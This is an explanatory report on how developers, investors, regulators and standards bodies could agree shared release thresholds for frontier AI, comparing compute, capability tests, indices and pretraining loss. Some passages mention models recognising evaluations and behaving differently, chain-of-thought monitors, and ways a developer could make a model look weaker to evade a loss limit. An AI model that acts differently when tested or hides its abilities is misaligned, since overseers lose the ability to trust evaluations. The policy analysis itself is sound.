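# Shared release thresholds for frontier AI models: how developers, investors, regulators and standards bodies could agree on them

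## What a release threshold is, and who would have to agree on one

A release threshold is a stated point beyond which an AI developer may make a model available to others only if specified safeguards are in place. The point might be a test score, a dangerous capability, or an estimate of the harm the model could cause. Competing developers share a threshold when they adhere to the same point and the same safeguards, whether by agreement or because a law requires it. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, and only a small number of companies build them. Several of those companies have their own thresholds, and during 2026 some called for common ones. As of early December 2026, no common numerical threshold appears to be in force.

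In April 2026, with no shared release threshold in place, one developer withheld a model from the public and another released a model that did about as well on a simulated cyberattack. On 7 April the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic said the model had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It gave access only to about 40 organisations, which were to use the model to repair their own software and open-source code. Sixteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran both models through the same 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according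 to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had finished it. A difference of one run in ten is too small to rank the two, and GPT-5.5 did better on a range of other hacking tasks.

The two companies' decisions differed less than they first appear to. OpenAI put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and kept versions with fewer guardrails for vetted security professionals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version of Mythos. Still, each company decided alone and by a different route. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the release, OpenAI applied its safety framework, the published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.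 It rated GPT-5.5 "High" in cybersecurity but below "Critical", the level of a model that can attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws with no human help. When OpenAI tested the model on widely used, hardened programs, it produced no working attack of critical severity on any of them in their standard configurations. Anthropic stated in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

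Under a shared threshold, both companies would have run the same test against the same definition, and the same result would have brought the same duties. If OpenAI's guardrails had passed, it could still have released GPT-5.5, and Anthropic could have released its model behind similar guardrails. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to wait. The people who repair software had the most at stake. Graham had guessed that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months, and they were counting on that time. How much of it they got depended on what Anthropic's competitors chose to do.

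### Release thresholds, development limits and scope thresholds

Writers on AI policy use "threshold" for several things, some of which are easy to confuse with a release threshold. OpenAI's "High" rating works as a release threshold because the company activated safeguards for the launch of GPT-5.5 once it decided to treat the model as High.

A development limit is a stated point at which training or internal use must stop until a condition is met, whether or not anyone outside the company receives the model. OpenAI proposed one for the whole industry on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on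 superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, to set the limits. He gave no figure or date for the first one, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

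A scope threshold determines which models or companies a rule covers. Suppose a law applies only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer whose model exceeds that number has to obey the law, which may require only a published report. The threshold itself does not prohibit release. The law may contain no safety limit, although readers often mistake a large number in a statute for one.

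Any of these can rest on different kinds of measurement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguished the main kinds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

- A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. Developers can measure it easily, but better training methods can yield a dangerous model for less compute, and the Forum thought it useful at best as an initial filter.
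- A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic has one for models that can significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.
- A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given severity may be before it becomes unacceptable. Aviation regulators set such figures, for example a probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have a long record of accidents and well-understood failures to work from, and AI developers have neither.

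Anthropic's system card shows how far practice is from a risk threshold. For regulatory purposes, the company's definition of a catastrophe includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a level of severity, but to turn it into a risk threshold, someone would also have to specify the highest probability of such an incident that society will tolerate.

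### The points in a model's life at which a threshold can apply

Public release comes late in the series of decisions a developer makes about a model. Before training, there is only a plan to judge, which covers the compute, the data and the results the developer expects. A threshold at this point has to rest on a forecast or on compute, which the developer can count in advance. During training, engineers save snapshots of the unfinished model and can test them. Anthropic had early indications from training that Mythos Preview would be unusually strong.

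Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. A rule that covered only release would not have applied during those six weeks, although the model could already do most of what later caused alarm. This is the main argument for having development limits as well as release thresholds.

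In a limited release, the developer gives access to chosen outsiders on agreed terms. Anthropic's partners, for example, could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. General release opens the model to any customer, but the developer still runs it on computers it controls, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the service. A model can be in limited and general release at the same time. Anthropic later released a single new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, lacks the relevant safeguards. If a threshold specified only the model and not its configuration, it would be unclear how it applied to each form.

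The last stage, which many developers never reach, is releasing the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the developer's filters and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, even though the developer never decided to release them.

An earlier threshold therefore covers more of the risks but has to be applied with weaker evidence. A limit before training would prevent every later harm, but it would sometimes stop models that would have been harmless, since nobody can test a model that does not exist. By general release the evidence is far better, but the developer has already taken the risks of building and using the model.

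### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies first jointly accepted the principle of a threshold in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Others joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*.

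Each company that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA) promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to assess how close its models were to them. Each also promised to explain in advance what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying the model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below it. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company was to publish a safety framework setting this out by the next summit, in France.

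Each company still decided almost everything that would make its thresholds comparable with another company's. It could define them by capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model, or other factors. It set the level, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. It also chose the safeguards and judged whether they were enough. Signatories undertook to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks. But a company had to explain how it arrived at its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it had to be possible to assess whether a model had breached the thresholds.

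The Mythos Preview system card shows how much discretion a developer can have over its own threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for models that "significantly help" capable groups to create novel chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models had already passed this threshold, because they make such groups generally more productive. It argued that this reading missed the danger the policy was meant to address, concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. The argument is reasonable and Anthropic made it publicly, but the same company wrote the rule, interpreted it, applied it to its own product and proposed to amend it.

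Governments at Seoul aimed for something more uniform. In a separate ministerial statement, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for developing and deploying frontier AI, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In practice, companies then produced separate frameworks, most of them built on capability thresholds. The calls of November 2026 were an attempt to return to common thresholds. In backing Pachocki's essay, Altman asked developers to work jointly on norms for evaluating models and for attacking one another's safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use.

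### Who controls what

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, policy researcher Miles Brundage says that governing frontier AI requires three things: a detailed, mutually agreed definition of "safe and secure enough", reasons for developers to follow it, and evidence that they do. No single party can provide all three.

Developers decide whether to release a model. They are the first to know what it can do, and nobody else can stop a launch unless a law gives them that power. Standards bodies write common requirements or tests and decide what counts as a pass. A test from a respected body gives competitors something definite to agree on, but the body usually can't make anyone take it. Regulators can make the test a legal duty, with penalties, within their own jurisdictions. Brundage would prefer a US federal law that fines violators of a specific set of standards and rewards companies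 for honestly reporting their mistakes.

Investors, insurers and customers can influence developers through money and contracts. An investor can examine a developer's safety practices before a large loan or share purchase, an insurer can charge less to a company that meets a higher standard, and a government department or a bank can refuse to buy a model that has not passed. Brundage wants several of these pressures at once, partly because a company may fear lawsuits more than higher premiums, or the reverse, and partly because the industry can capture a single enforcer more easily. He is less sure about insurance, and notes that cyber insurance has not clearly succeeded.

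Auditors do different work from the outside evaluators who test models, though the same organisation may do both. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 for OpenAI in early April 2026 and reported on what they could do. An auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its own rules in responding to those findings, which would require internal documents as well as access to the model. Brundage groups whistleblower protection with auditing, since an employee may know of evidence that no auditor has thought to request.

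### Agreement on levels, on transparency and on governance

These parties can agree on a good deal without agreeing on a threshold. The Seoul text had separate headings for assessing and controlling risk, accountability inside the company, and transparency to outsiders. Later coalitions have made more progress on accountability and transparency than on assessing and controlling risk.

The "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026 is mostly an agreement on transparency. Six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models, and the companies also agreed to allow some independent testing. The signatories promised to develop common technical standards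 and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit did not report any capability level at which these commitments would prevent a release. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

An agreement on safety levels is more demanding for its members. A company can publish test results whatever its next model can do, but if it has accepted a safety level, it may have to hold back a finished product while a competitor outside the agreement sells one. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and Anews reported that it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

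The main governance agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026 and which has no legal force. Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that each company is due to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. A set of minimum internal standards is due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and a committee of independent board members aims to meet by the same day to review compliance. Reuters reported no common capability level among the terms, and if each company writes its internal standards separately, each auditor could be checking against a different set.

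## Choosing what to measure

Developers have to agree on what to measure before they can agree on a threshold. An ideal measure would rise with the danger a model poses, and developers would know its value before release, preferably before their own staff began to use the model. A given value would mean the same thing at every company, and no company could make a powerful model look weak. No measure now in use meets all four criteria. The main candidates are training compute, tests of dangerous capabilities, indices that combine many test scores, and loss, which is a model's average error in predicting text. OpenAI proposed loss in November 2026, and most of the recent argument has been about that proposal.

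### Training compute

A developer can work out training compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, often a word or part of one. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under 10^26. The count means the same thing at every company, so it works well for deciding which models a statute covers.

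Compute is a poorer guide to danger because, as the Frontier Model Forum noted, better methods need less of it. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations takes 5 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold with the same abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who made this point in a personal capacity. The employee wrote that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so a measure of prediction is much better than compute alone. A developer could also leave some training compute out of the count, such as the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

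In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its workloads in hours of chip use, sort them into capabilities research and other work, and publish the shares. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that basic logs would not stop a company determined to cheat, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

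Anthropic already reports how it allocates compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds two measures: the share of AI research that AI performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents. These figures could support a limit on how fast a company advances. But they describe the company, so a regulator could not use them to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

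### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests are the measure closest to the harm that thresholds are meant to prevent. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack. This measured an ability that defenders have reason to fear, and it allowed a direct comparison of two companies' models. Most companies base their own thresholds on such tests.

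A test covers only the dangers its designers thought of. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects the next generation of models to have new abilities, and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become more aware of being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so a good result would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

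Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a benchmark can't rank models that all score near the maximum. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports Pachocki's view that models had largely saturated the existing benchmarks by the time GPT-4 arrived. Saturation matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, since a regulator needs to know only whether a model has passed the dangerous point. But a second, higher threshold would require harder tests, so someone has to keep writing them.

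*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues the opposite, that benchmarks make models look more capable than they are. Test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. The essay cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where models managed much shorter tasks than the benchmark trends predict. If the same holds for dangerous tasks, a threshold based on tests would stop some models too early. Stopping a model too early has drawbacks, but developers can correct that mistake after further study, whereas they can't always undo a release that came too soon.

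### Combined capability indices

An index combines many test scores into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Like an IQ score, it estimates a model's general tendency to do well on tests.

The index measures finished models, so it captures gains from every stage of training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability measures and checked which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration.

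The units are harder to defend. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of each step, as they do in Epoch's index. The post also suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete may be a shared artefact.

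Even without that dispute, the index is too imprecise for a sharp limit. Epoch put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If developers had agreed on a limit of 155, nobody could have said with confidence whether that model had crossed it. An average can also conceal danger, because a model with mediocre general scores but exceptional skill in virology would stay under the limit.

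Outsiders can usually calculate an index only for public models, which lag behind the ones companies use internally. METR studied Anthropic with access to internal information and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone would also have been consistent with a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included.

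### OpenAI's proposal to use loss

Language models go through pretraining before RL. In pretraining, a model reads a vast body of text and learns to predict each token from those before it. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Averaged over a test text of N tokens, this is

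loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens).

Researchers also call this average log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki's case for loss rests on a result from information theory that a good predictor is also a good compressor, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that the other methods of AI development mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset. If he is right, better compression should lead to new abilities, including ones that nobody has designed a test for. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, long before they have a product to release.

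He supported the argument with figures that developers normally keep secret. They give the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the models' training data. The middle column below converts each loss into a typical probability for the correct token (e raised to minus the loss), assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

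| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
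| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further abilities, of unknown kind |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. Answers to long-standing questions then began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's internal chat, Free Press Journal reported. Pachocki thinks AI research could follow the same pattern, with a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

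He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow the first. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is his forecast of where new abilities will appear, not the proposed limit. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

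Eight days later, in a statement by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommended using it alongside other evaluations. It wanted progress beyond the first threshold to depend on monitorability, the ability to tell what a model is doing and why, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Under this plan, loss would determine when developers have to stop, and monitorability would determine when they may continue. So far, only loss has a scale. OpenAI accepted that applying such standards would always require some judgement.

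Pachocki listed four weaknesses in his own measure, which Mint's *Explained* reproduced:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It does not register advances made outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do and leaves its loss unchanged.
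- Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, smaller gains in loss will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

The last of these would make it hard to decide where to set a limit. Suppose the floor were 0.60. The drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would then have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error (0.08 out of 0.39). An equal drop from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four-fifths of the avoidable error that remained (0.08 out of 0.10).

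### How well loss has tracked ability so far

OpenAI's own curve is mixed evidence. Mowshowitz noted that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, and Epoch's index accelerated, but almost all of OpenAI's improvement came from RL and other work after pretraining. A limit based on loss alone would therefore have barely reflected it.

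Loss then began to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which would leave little time to negotiate an industry standard.

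Whether that rate will last depends on what caused it. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly automation. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) for a more ordinary default explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the gain from that backlog would not recur. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that there is little test data.

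Nobody used the scale to predict abilities before they appeared, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it, and Pachocki himself stressed that this was not obvious in advance. The table above therefore records where abilities appeared in one company's models, and its entry for 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from a handful of points. That entry is a reason for caution in that range, but not for choosing 0.70 over 0.72 as the limit.

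### Replies from other developers

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He was more doubtful about basing a limit on it, and wrote that a complete system for pacing development would need to mitigate the drawbacks of loss. He stressed that loss does not depend on RL, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants. His main concern is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, should not proceed without human oversight.

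In Kaplan's description of the proposal, each laboratory would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them. A common limit on loss requires figures that are comparable across companies. Mowshowitz thinks the figures need not be comparable at first, because how each company's models progress matters most. A rule based on that progress might forbid each developer from going more than 0.05 below its current best loss. This would avoid most problems of comparison, but it would preserve the current gaps between the leader and its followers, so the followers would have little reason to accept it.

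PYMNTS reported further objections from Microsoft's AI chief, who says that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a mathematical paper, helps to explain how a more accurate model can have worse perplexity. If a new model is more confident than an old one, its perplexity will be worse unless its accuracy has risen enough to match. Suppose every token in a text has only two possible values. One model picks the right value 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.90, for a loss of 0.325. Another is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its loss is higher, at 0.378, because its rare mistakes are penalized heavily. Small differences in loss can therefore mislead, but this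 doesn't overturn the broad trend in OpenAI's figures, where much lower loss came with plainly greater ability.

### The tokenizer problem

Loss per token is hard to compare across developers, partly because each designs its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces, each piece is easier to predict, so the loss per token falls even though the model understands no more. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look significantly closer to the limit than they are.

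An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. Lab A reports a loss of 0.80 nats per token, a nat being the unit that natural logarithms give, and its tokens average 4 bytes of text. Lab B reports 0.70 nats per token, and its tokens average 3 bytes. Lab B seems to have the better model. To compare them fairly, divide each loss by the bytes per token, and then by ln 2 (about 0.693) to convert nats into bits:

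- Lab A: 0.80 ÷ 4 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 0.289 bits per byte
- Lab B: 0.70 ÷ 3 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 0.337 bits per byte

Lab A's model predicts this text better than Lab B's. It could compress a million bytes of the text to about 36,000 bytes, while Lab B's would need about 42,000. Yet under a limit of 0.75 nats per token, Lab B would have to stop and Lab A could continue.

Lab B could also easily avoid the limit by changing its tokenizer. If it switched to 4-byte tokens and its model predicted the text exactly as well as before, its loss per token would rise to about 0.93, well clear of the limit. Tokenizer changes may distort even a single company's curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures do not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o.

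Several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is indeed simple. Manheim answered that, in a good-faith attempt at a common rule, other companies should not have to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

### What a common test text would and would not fix

Developers could settle the rest of the comparison problem by measuring every model on the same text and reporting bits per byte. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that a third party could put together such a text fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it from time to time, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. Competitors could then compare an honest developer's figure with their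 own.

Someone would still have to choose the text. OpenAI's sample is computer code, and a company that trained mostly on code would score better on it than one that trained mostly on scientific papers, regardless of which model was more dangerous. A mixture of code, biology and ordinary prose would be fairer, but the parties would have to agree on how much weight to give each. They would face much the same argument over how to weight a capability index.

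Testing every model on the same text would not stop a developer from making its model look weak. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch this at once, but a company could find subtler methods, such as training on data that worsens the model's predictions in a way that is hard to reverse. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They add that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if a company has a genuine reason to train its model on something other than predicting the next token.

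In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy on a known text, but thought loss was harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives. He is probably right about an ordinary company that wants a good model, since pretraining aims to lower loss. But a company about to reach a limit has an incentive to make its model's loss look higher.

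Even with honest figures, developers could keep improving their training methods without using them in a large run. Larsen and colleagues warn that if the limit on loss were later relaxed, or a company broke it, the unused advances could produce a burst of progress. In the meantime, a competitor might steal them. They note that almost every way of slowing AI has a version of this problem, and still think the limit would do good, though less than other proposals.

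A limit on pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning (RL), whatever text the loss is measured on. Suppose the agreed limit forbids a loss below 0.75, and a developer pretrains a model to 0.76, then spends six months using RL to teach it to find and exploit flaws in software. The model's cyberattack abilities might grow enormously, but the developer would have broken no rule, because the pretrained model's loss would still be 0.76. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for RL to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then probably design still stronger systems despite the cap.

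Pretraining loss is better suited to a development limit than to a release threshold. During pretraining, it can give warning that a model is entering a range where new abilities may appear, before anyone knows what to test for. By release, the developer has a finished model, with its RL and safeguards in place, and has to test what that model can do. The developer also has to test again after each major round of RL, because the pretraining loss won't reflect what RL has changed.

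## Setting the level and the safeguards it requires

Once developers have chosen a measure, they have to decide what level triggers a duty and what that duty is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if a developer released the model without further safeguards. Once a model has crossed it, an acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Companies have reached similar views about which abilities are dangerous, but they differ much more on how good the safeguards must be and what happens when they fall short.

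### How far company thresholds already agree

In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The threats the frameworks covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

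Several companies have revised their frameworks since then. The table below draws on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The entries for Meta and xAI, and the wording of Google's weapons threshold, are as METR recorded them in December 2025.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Safeguard required | Can it stop a release? |
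|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential; or replaces scarce experts in creating novel ones | No threshold | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly through automation | Weapons: filters, access controls, red-teaming, security. AI research: stronger security, logging of development work, alignment checks | Sometimes. Firm commitments to delay cover only the AI research threshold and depend on competitors |
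| OpenAI | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts develop highly dangerous novel threats, or makes a threat unaided | High: significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical: attacks many hardened systems unaided | Tracks self-improvement as a category with its own thresholds | High: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Critical: the same during development | Yes, and Critical can stop development |
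| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with attacks enough to raise the risk of severe harm | Research ability that could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks | Deployment safeguards, backed by a safety case; security for the weights | Yes, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Meta (METR) | Lets less skilled actors carry out complex weapons work; or helps skilled ones make high-impact or novel agents | Uniquely enables a catastrophic attack | Not covered | Measures that bring the risk below the critical level | Yes, and development stops if they fail |
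| xAI (METR) | Treats such weapons as malicious use, with numerical benchmarks | Treats cyber weapons the same way | Not listed; covers loss of control | Limits on use; security for the weights | Yes, but no condition for halting development |

The frameworks are most similar on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds both concern people with basic technical training, so a trial in which science graduates attempt laboratory tasks with and without a model could inform both companies' decisions. A model could still cross one company's threshold and not the other's, because OpenAI's High level covers help with known biological or chemical threats, while Anthropic's threshold requires a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

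Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, seven weeks after conceding that Mythos Preview had crossed the old one on a literal reading. The company now considers whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. There may be only hundreds of such specialists. This question is more concrete than whether a model "significantly helps", but experts still have to use judgement to answer it.

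Automated AI research is the least settled area. Under one of Anthropic's two tests, AI progress would have to be double the fastest pace sustained without significant help from AI. If effective compute, which combines training scale and the efficiency of the methods, normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet the test. METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, so it would be hard to tell whether the company had reached this point. Anthropic would also have to judge whether automation was the cause. It has revised the definition twice since February and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to apply.

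Companies use many of the same safeguards: refusals trained into the model, filters on requests, vetting of users who want wider access, monitoring, and protection of the weights. They have not agreed on how effective these must be. OpenAI wants the risk sufficiently minimised, Google DeepMind wants an acceptable residual risk, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. An outsider could not tell from any of these phrases whether a particular filter is good enough. A commentary on OpenAI's current framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. An outside assessment of Google's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

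The consequences of lacking adequate safeguards also differ. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, and its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing.

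### GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model that OpenAI released

Astra was the first model to reach Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber level. On 7 August 2026, before releasing the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. It confirmed the classification on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

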